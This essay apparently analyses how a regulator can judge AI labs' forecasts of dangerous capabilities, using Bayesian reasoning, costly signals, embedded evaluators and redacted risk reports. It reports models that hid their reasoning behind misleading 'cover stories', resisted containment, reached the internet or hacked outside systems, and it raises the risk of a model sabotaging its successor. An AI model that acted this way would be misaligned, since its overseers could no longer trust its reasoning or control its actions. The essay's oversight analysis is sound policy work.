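Compulsory incident reports might belong in the 5 per cent column, a waiting period between models in the 30 per cent column and a ban on a training run in the 60 per cent column. The regulator can try several priors and see whether her decision changes. If it stays the same, she doesn't need to settle which forecasters to trust. If it changes, the choice of prior matters more than the argument over whether to defer to labs or discount them. For example, moving the prior from 1 to 25 per cent reduces the evidence she needs by a factor of 33.

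### Can an alarming claim justify anything?

One objection is that the probability needed to justify a measure falls as the threatened loss grows. If the loss is 20, a measure that costs 1 is justified once the probability reaches 5 per cent. If the loss is a million, the probability need only be one in a million, which almost no regulator could rule out. Anyone who wants a rule could then get it by describing a worse disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

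The regulator should use her own analysts' estimate of the loss, not the lab's, because the lab can easily overstate it. She should also count the harm that the measure itself might do. Suppose a lab warns of a one-in-100,000 chance of a disaster with a loss of a million. The expected loss is 10, which seems to justify spending 1 to prevent it. But if a rushed ban had the same chance of causing an equal disaster, for example by handing the lead to a more careless developer, the two risks would cancel out. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small well enough to know which is larger.

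This weakens the objection in the current debate, where serious estimates are in the tens of per cent rather than one in a million. A regulator who thinks a dangerous capability has a 14 per cent chance of arriving isn't being swayed by a tiny chance of a huge loss. The objection still has force against a drastic measure justified by a small probability of a very large loss.

A regulator can also choose measures that are easy to undo. Suppose a waiting period costs 1 for every six months it lasts. A fixed five-year rule costs 10, so if it would prevent a loss of 20, it is justified only if the probability of that loss is at least 50 per cent. A rule that lapses after six months unless she renews it costs 1 if the alarm proves false, so a probability of 5 per cent is enough to justify it. This assumes that the danger would fall within those months or that she would renew the rule in time.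 Some costs also outlast the rule, since a lab that loses customers while it waits may not get them back. Mowshowitz suggests a related test, under which a plan is bad if it works only when superintelligence arrives after 2027, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence not arrive by then.

Often the best first step is to pay for better information. Suppose the regulator puts the probability of danger at 10 per cent and is considering a measure that costs 6 and averts a loss of 20, so her threshold for acting is 30 per cent. Without more evidence she does nothing, and her expected loss is 2. Suppose an inspection would detect a real danger 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is none, the same rates as the cautious lab. If she acts only when the inspection is positive, the measure costs her 1.08 on average and missed dangers add 0.2, for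 a total of 1.28. The inspection saves her 0.72, which is the most she should pay for it. Another statement from the talkative lab would be worth nothing to her, because she wouldn't act on it.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard for others to verify, but that the missing material could help other developers move faster. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted this as a reason not to publish the material, but not as a reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence,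 and asked for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic's answer should affect his estimate either way, since trade secrecy makes it harder to explain a refusal to show evidence even in private.

Inspections also take time. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, so if a lab warns of a danger two months away and a regulator then orders a similar assessment, she will get the result too late. Unless she had arranged access before the warning, she would have to decide using the estimate she already had.

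## Do staff warnings, agreement among labs and costly delays add weight?

A regulator who can't see a lab's evidence can still consider how many people make the same claim and what they give up by making it. In 2026, lab staff signed letters, spoke to reporters and resigned, and two labs interrupted their own work.

### A letter, a leak and a resignation

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later reached 1,386.

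The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", but gave no test result, date or probability. Most of them risked little by signing. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, so a junior engineer could sign without defying anybody. The request would also affect every lab, so nobody was asking their own employer to fall behind.

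Some of the personal comments under the letter are more informative. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had worked on capability evaluations for three years, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Like METR's November report, his comment is persuasive because it reports something unexpected. But John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed to help establish "common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate, which is a political aim rather than evidence.

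In November, Axios published a more alarming account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources said many employees no longer believed that the labs could safely release their newest internal models. They described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover story" versions of it.

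Mills printed no test results. Public evidence supports part of the claim about the models' power, since an unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the claims about control rest on the sources' word. Anonymous sources may lose their jobs if their employers identify them, but their reputations don't suffer if they are wrong. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety, so they had a reason to pressure those executives.

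Neither company's spokesperson disputed the account in the replies Mills quotes. This mildly supports it, since a company that wants to reassure customers has reason to deny a false, damaging story. But only half of this story was damaging. The other half was that Anthropic had models far more powerful than anything it sold, which investors read five days after its shares began trading.

Jacob Coxon gave up more than the other speakers. He spent three years working on pretraining, the first main stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares were due to vest. He still holds equity in OpenAI, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he is leaving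 the industry.

Coxon's evidence was mostly about what other people believe. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. But Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

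If Coxon is right about his colleagues, a regulator can take their warnings as sincere, but she learns much less about whether they are true.

### Counting the same evidence several times

Suppose a regulator's prior is 10 per cent and three labs each issue a forecast with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the labs reached their views independently, she multiplies the ratios to get about 3.4, and her estimate rises to 27 per cent. If two of the labs are only repeating the first, the three forecasts together have a ratio of 1.5, and her estimate rises to 14 per cent.

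Real labs are somewhere between fully independent and copying one another. Suppose each lab would say "imminent" 90 per cent of the time if that were true and 60 per cent if it were false, and there is an even chance that the three are copying one another. All three would then say "imminent" 81 per cent of the time if it were true and 41 per cent if it were false. The ratio is about 2, which raises her estimate to 18 per cent.

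Labs can end up repeating one another because their staff change employers, as Coxon did, study the same benchmarks and hear the same rumours. The July letter is an extreme case, because everyone signed one text. If each of the 1,386 signatures had a likelihood ratio of only 1.01 and all were independent, their combined ratio would be nearly a million. No letter without evidence in it should make a regulator that certain, so the information in the signatures must overlap almost completely.

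Disagreement among labs can be more informative than agreement. If two of these labs say "imminent", the third stays silent and the three are independent, the silence has a likelihood ratio of a quarter. That outweighs both forecasts, so the regulator's estimate falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent.

A regulator can find out how much the labs' evidence overlaps by privately asking each one, on the same day, for its estimate and the main result behind it. If three labs name the same public benchmark, their estimates amount to one piece of evidence.

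### When rivals correct one another

Speakers with opposed interests can be more useful than speakers who agree. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between opposed speakers can lead even a naive listener to the truth, provided their evidence can be verified.

Suppose a capability's true nearness is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A lab wants the regulator's estimate to be as high as possible, a chipmaker that fears new rules wants it as low as possible, and both have the same evidence. If her estimate is 0.6, the chipmaker gains by showing her the evidence that lowers it to 0.4, and if it is 0.2, the lab gains by showing her the evidence that raises it. She doesn't need to ask what either is hiding. But if both wanted her estimate to be high, neither would have a reason to correct an estimate of 0.6.

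Cheap talk gives a similar result. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan (2001) analysed a listener who hears two fully informed experts in turn. If both are biased in the same direction, she does no better than by consulting the less biased one alone. In the earlier example, a lab with a bias of 0.05 cut the regulator's variance by 81 per cent, and she would gain nothing by also hearing a lab with a bias of 0.2 in the same direction. If the experts are biased in opposite directions, the listener always gains from hearing both, and she may learn the exact truth if they can rebut each other.

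Marco Battaglini (2002) found that a regulator can do better still by asking about two things at once. Suppose one lab exaggerates how soon a capability will arrive but has no reason to mislead her about its danger, while a developer of open-weight models plays down the danger but has no stake in the date. She can ask the lab only about the danger and the developer only about the date, and each will answer honestly. In Battaglini's model, this works however large the biases are, as long as they aren't in the same direction.

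Competition can also improve the choice of tests. Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica extended their model of persuasion to several speakers and found that if each is free to run any test, competition never leaves the listener with less information than collusion would. In the earlier example, a lab's lenient test led the regulator to act in 600 of 1,000 cases, though the danger was real in only 300 of them. A rival that wanted her not to act could run a perfect test on those 600 cases, and she would then act only in the 300 dangerous ones. A rival that also wanted her to act would have no reason to add a test.

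AI labs meet these conditions poorly. Most of them lean the same way on dates, and neither rival labs nor opponents such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang have access to a lab's internal models. When Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market Mythos Preview, he was questioning its motive, which a rival can do without any evidence about the model.

The conditions hold better for released models, because rivals can buy and test them. A regulator can reasonably expect someone to expose an exaggerated report about a public model, but not an exaggerated forecast based on a private one.

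### What makes a signal costly enough

Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an action can be informative when words are not. In his example, employers can't observe job applicants' ability, but able people find education less of a burden. If the difference is large enough, only able people will get a degree, so employers can use degrees to identify them even if the education taught them nothing.

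Delaying a model can work in the same way. Suppose any lab gains 5 if regulators believe its warning of danger, and loses 6 in sales if it delays. A lab that fears an accident also gains 3 from the delay, because it expects the extra safety work to prevent some of the damage. Its net loss from delaying is 3, which is less than the 5 it gains from being believed, so it delays. A lab without that fear would lose 6 to gain 5, so it doesn't. A regulator who sees a delay can conclude that the lab fears an accident.

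| Value of being believed | Cost to a lab that fears an accident | Cost to a lab that does not | Who would delay, if a delay convinced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6 | Only the lab that fears an accident |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Both, so a delay proves nothing |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | Neither |
| 7 | 3 | 6 | Both, so a delay proves nothing |

In the second row, a delay costs so little that even an unworried lab might choose one. In the third, it costs so much that even a worried lab carries on, so the absence of a delay doesn't show that a lab is unworried. In the last row, the delay costs as much as in the first, but people reward it more, for example during a public argument about safety, so it stops being informative.

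A regulator rarely knows how much a delay cost a lab. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that it cost so little that any lab would have made it. A frightened lab would delay whatever the cost, but a calm one would do so only if the cost were that low. The delay is therefore three times as likely if the lab is afraid, which is a likelihood ratio of 3. If she previously thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the lab was afraid, she should now put it at 75 per cent.

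In *Decoding Intentions*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals into four kinds:

- tying hands, or making a public commitment that is embarrassing to break
- sunk costs, which the sender pays from the start
- instalment costs, which the sender will go on paying in the future
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may later recover.

Public commitments are the weakest of these kinds of evidence for judging a lab's forecasts, unless outsiders can tell when the lab has broken one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever came to believe that nobody could do so safely, but outsiders can't check what the company believes. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues more generally that a statement of ethical commitment is not a signal by itself. Regulators also have to ask how easily a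 company could send a signal without doing what the signal is supposed to show.

### How much the labs' delays cost them

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

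The AI Futures Project's estimate suggests that the delay was not costly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. If the delay also set Anthropic back only a few days against its rivals, its cost is closer to the second row of the table than the first. Anthropic may still lose more than that in sales if its next product comes out six weeks late.

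Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. That would be about $140 billion if the company was still worth $2 trillion. Rumours of a breakthrough against encryption had spread over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. But if delays do raise a lab's share price, a lab with no concerns about its model will also have a reason to delay.

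A delay in a secret project is also easy to fake. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the time and computing power on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader answered that somebody would probably expose a pause that was only a cover. Coxon's resignation makes exposure more plausible, but a regulator would do better to ask for Anthropic's training schedule from before the decision to pause.

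Anthropic's staffing changes may be a stronger signal. Nolan reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company's main work slows while they are away. Better security partly offsets that loss, however, because it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset from theft.

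Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models in its research, and the delay recurs with every model. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their figure does not independently support Lifland's, because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

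The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for the whole industry. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he changed the lower speed from 50 km/h to 85.

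The rule may become a more informative signal over time, though. Anthropic calls it an experiment, and two weeks matter little when no rival is close behind. If the company kept the 14-day wait even after a competitor had overtaken it, the rule would hurt its business, and a lab that didn't believe in the danger would probably have dropped it.

OpenAI paused for a different reason. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company explained that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had also said the July break-in at Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training. Any competent company would stop to fix a security failure, whatever it thought about superintelligence,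 so these pauses are weak evidence of OpenAI's beliefs.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing". A schedule fixed in advance would also be a better signal, because a lab could not time its delays for when they would hurt it least.

### Would labs that believed their forecasts behave like this?

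Many sceptics judge labs by what they have not given up. Karpf pointed to Anthropic's share sale. Others ask why a company that expects superintelligence in two years would sell advertising or build routine chatbot features.

A lab that expects superintelligence soon still has reasons to sell ordinary products. Training each new generation of models costs far more than the last, and a lab needs revenue to persuade investors to pay for it. A lab that gave superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 would also need customers in case it didn't.

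Selling shares and racing ahead are harder to explain, since Amodei says the race is dangerous. The usual defence is that stopping alone would make things worse. Amodei's company, Anthropic, has argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation it wants. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, gave an illustration in which Anthropic believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 per cent chance if anybody else does. Stopping alone would then double the risk of it going badly from 20 to 40 per cent.

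Now suppose the risk would fall to 5 per cent if every lab slowed down together. Anthropic should stop if it thinks the others are at least 57 per cent likely to follow. At 57 per cent, the expected risk from stopping, which is 5 per cent if the others follow and 40 per cent if they don't, equals the 20 per cent risk from continuing. Below that, a company that sincerely fears disaster will keep racing and ask governments to slow everyone down, which is roughly what Anthropic has done.

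This defence depends on the company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports Coxon's view that Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab. Each of its rivals can believe the same about itself, and if two labs do, both will race and at least one of them is wrong.

If a lab would race whether or not it believed its own warnings, as this defence holds, its racing isn't evidence that it disbelieves them, but the lab also can't cite its conduct as proof of sincerity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, gives a more mixed account, in which the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice,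 sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Of these, only the sacrifices are evidence that the company is sincere.

The labs' spending, such as Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, is better evidence that they believe the dates they forecast. But investors and suppliers would bear much of the loss if the forecasts were wrong, so a lab with private doubts might sign the same contracts. Coxon, by contrast, bore the loss himself by giving up shares he would have owned.

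### From a lab's fear to the danger itself

Even a delay that proved a lab feared an accident would be weak evidence that a dangerous capability was near. Suppose a lab fears an accident 80 per cent of the time when the capability is near, and still 50 per cent of the time when it is far off, because anxious people are drawn to this work. If frightened labs always delayed and calm labs never did, a delay would have a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for the claim that the capability is near, and would raise a regulator's estimate from 10 per cent to 15. If calm labs also delayed a third of the time, the ratio would be 1.3 and the estimate would rise only to 13 per cent, although the same delay would have a ratio of 3 for the claim that the lab was afraid.

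A regulator should therefore ask what prompted the lab to act. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident or specific concern lay behind the delay, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". If that is right, the delay is evidence of a worry that Anthropic has had for years, and the regulator learns almost nothing from it about the company's newest models. OpenAI's September pause was much weaker evidence of what the lab believed, but it followed an incident in which a model reached the internet when it was not supposed to. The regulator can ask to see the records of that incident.

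## How can a lab's evidence be checked without being published?

A lab may have good reasons not to publish the results behind a forecast, but several arrangements now let outsiders examine them. These range from private briefings for officials to mathematical proofs that anyone can check on a computer. They can show what a model does today or how fast a lab is working, but they can't directly verify a forecast.

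### Telling a government in confidence

On 2 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement, posted by Anthropic (2026), that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and the labs had consulted officials on what to disclose and when.

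Showing evidence to experts in confidence works well for a mathematical weakness, because an expert who sees the argument can confirm it without trusting the lab. Governments have also acted as though this weakness is real. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to switch sooner to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a US briefing, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use. That confirmation is weaker evidence if the agency relied on American analysis than if its own mathematicians worked through the result.

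Everyone else received only the conclusions, which seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA separately called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the three agencies together saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a flaw that isn't an immediate threat could still endanger secrets that have to last for decades, but outsiders can't tell whether that explains the difference. Johnson's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) took the labs' wording as a strong sign that no cryptographic catastrophe is imminent.

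The labs are also withholding the exact timing of their discoveries, which would matter a lot to a forecaster. A weakness that a model found in an afternoon is much stronger evidence of its ability than one that a team of researchers took three months to find with the model's help.

Anthropic did publish another set of results. On 30 November, it released four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, with results found by an internal Claude model. The most important is a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. In its *Initial Assessment* (November 2026), a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the algorithm does not break the US standards, but expected the attack to improve. By 3 December, NIST, the agency that sets those standards, had also assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. Because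 the papers are public, any cryptographer can read them and dispute the panel's forecast.

In a private briefing, officials see only what the lab chooses to show them. A refusal to show evidence even in confidence is a bad sign, but officials can't ask about a result they have never heard of. A government may also have its own reasons for secrecy. The NSA, for instance, breaks codes as well as protecting them. Access for one government also doesn't help others. A House of Commons committee, for example, has so far failed to get the unredacted METR report.

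### Government tests and quarterly summaries

Government testers can produce their own evidence about a model, as Britain's AISI did with Claude Mythos Preview. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before public release. According to the blogger Goryachev, the government finalised the framework by early August with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI taking part, and testing can take up to 30 days before release.

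These tests let a government gather its own evidence of what a model can do instead of relying on reports. A model's failures are less informative than its successes, because the testers may not have brought out everything it can do. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that a better harness, the software around the model in an AI agent, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testers with a poor harness may therefore underestimate what the lab's own staff can do with the same model.

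The bigger weakness is timing, because the review is tied to public release. If a lab's staff started using a model in January and the company released it in June, a 30-day review would begin in May, after staff had spent four months using the model to help build its successor. If the lab never released the model, there would be no review. Forecasts of recursive self-improvement depend mostly on these internal models.

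Under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so a lab can be franker in them than in a public document.

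The lab writes the summary, and the office has no duty to test the models behind it. The words "any assessment" also leave a gap, because a lab that assesses less has less to summarise. The law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the summaries carry more weight than an essay. In June, Amodei (2026) described measures such as transparency laws as "not enough" in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

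### Evaluators inside the lab

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators. He wanted them to verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started. The company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

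Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage falls into one.

METR's November report on Anthropic best shows what such access can achieve. METR received data on several stages of training, the computing power used in each area and internal models' test scores, as well as Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews.

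This access can turn a vague claim that "AI is speeding up our research" into a measured rate. METR also learned the day each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment, because it puts models the public never saw on the same timeline as released ones. An evaluator could also use these dates to check whether Anthropic keeps its promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in its research.

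However, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider power than it has over the embedded team. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

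Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic's research. That is the part that matters most for forecasts, because without it the public can see an estimate of Anthropic's current pace but not the detailed reasons for expecting that pace to continue or stop.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the evaluators currently have less independence and authority. Anthropic chose METR and can end its access, whereas a US bank can't choose its supervisors, send them home or decide which findings they may report. The supervisors' agency can also order the bank to change its behaviour.

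Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show it is willing to criticise the company, but Anthropic can ignore the criticism, so Gyges's point about authority stands.

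Legal power does not guarantee a good result either. Supervisors at the US Federal Reserve found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

Evaluators are also a security risk, because anyone who wants a lab's secrets can attack an evaluator instead of the lab. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole one of its access keys for public models, and in May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that held several labs' secrets would be a more attractive target than METR was then.

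### Risk reports with passages removed

A lab can also publish a redacted version of its argument that its models are safe enough and let an outsider read the full text. Anthropic has done this with METR since METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts. METR admitted then that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March and commented on the redactions in the public version.

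This kind of review can test whether a lab's evidence supports its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", a mistake that a reader who saw only the survey's summary could not have found.

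A lab can also keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, such as internal tests and monitoring. METR did not consider whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. A regulator should therefore ask the reviewer to list any evidence missing from the unredacted report, as well as the lab's redactions.

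The main reader of Anthropic's unredacted reports is currently a non-profit that Anthropic invited. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. SB 53 offers a weaker safeguard. If a lab redacts documents the law requires it to publish, it must keep the full versions for five years, so investigators could later find out what it removed.

### Audits under the White House accord

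On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed companies should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
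- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of the above.

The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to show them to a regulator. A regulator who saw them would learn mainly whether a lab can detect dangerous behaviour and respond to it. That would help her assess warnings of harm, but tell her little about when a capability will arrive.

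The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that it makes industry self-regulation Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Amodei signed but called it only "a start", while Trump adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. According to Newsroom America's summary, a *Newsweek* commentary described morality as a poor way to regulate advanced AI.

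That same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The layers above the internal team matter because the team can find a problem and still fail to persuade executives. If an outside auditor reported directly to a board committee, such warnings would be harder to ignore, although the committee would still be part of the company.

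An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and Cotra argues that nobody has settled on methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, and that evidence about risk should be public so that researchers can develop those methods. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they would be audited against standards they wrote themselves. Cotra's argument is a strong reason for labs to publish as much of their method as possible, even when they have to withhold the results.

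### Proofs that a computer can check

Some results can be checked without access to the lab. Anthropic's lattice papers came with proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a small program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. A regulator can therefore accept the result without trusting Anthropic, but she needs a mathematician to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the English summary, because a correct proof of a much weaker theorem would also pass the check.

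A checked proof of a hard new theorem is excellent evidence that a person or a model can now produce such a proof. If experts had tried and failed for years, the lab's claim that its internal model found the proof becomes quite believable. But the proof doesn't show how many attempts the lab made, what they cost or how much people helped.

Suppose one lab tries its model on 10 open problems and solves three, while another tries 1,000 and solves three. Each publishes three flawless proofs, but their success rates are 30 per cent and 0.3 per cent. The regulator needs to know the number of attempts before she can judge what the models will do next year. She also can't tell from the finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis whether Claude or the Anthropic employee who worked with it had the important ideas. An evaluator embedded in the lab could find out from the working logs. Alternatively, the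 regulator could choose the problems herself and ask for every result.

Publishing a proof also reveals the result, which is a serious drawback if the result is a way to attack cryptography. Cryptographers have been working on this problem since the 1980s. Shafi Goldwasser, whom the labs cite in their joint statement, helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

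A simple challenge can test a lab's claim without revealing its method. Suppose a lab tells an official in confidence that it can break a certain kind of digital signature. She creates a new pair of keys, gives the lab the public one, and asks it to sign a message she has just made up. If the lab returns a valid signature, it has the ability it claimed. The labs say there is no immediate threat to the public, so their attacks may be too slow to work on full-length keys. In that case she could use shorter keys, but she would then have to judge how the attack scales to longer ones.

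### Amodei's outline and compulsory release

Most of these arrangements depend on the labs' goodwill. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. He wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions. State law matters for evidence too, because a federal law that overrode SB 53 without a similar duty would end California's quarterly summaries.

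The speed limit is a 60-to-90-day wait between models. Nobody outside a lab can tell when its staff start using a model in their research, so a regulator could hardly enforce the limit without embedded evaluators or access to the lab's records. In September, Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that no lab be allowed to use a model to build its successor until the public has been able to use it for at least 90 days. Anybody could then test the model, and regulators would no longer have to rely on the lab's account of what its internal models can do.

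Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects the gap between internal and public models to grow without such a rule. Releasing a model slows a lab's research because the lab has to build safety filters, deal with lawyers and cloud partners, and train the model for ordinary tasks such as designing slides. The leading lab may also expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current models, so it will have less and less reason to release them.

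The main objection concerns security. Some people inside the labs think their best models are already too dangerous to release, because a determined user might get past the safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel replies that a model with such weak safeguards is even more dangerous when it is used to build the next generation.

His reply is convincing about models that might act against their developers' wishes, since such a model could sabotage its successor. It is less convincing about misuse, because the public includes people who want to build weapons and will try thousands of prompts, while a lab can limit an internal model to vetted staff and monitor them. A model could therefore be reasonably safe for supervised research but unsafe to release.

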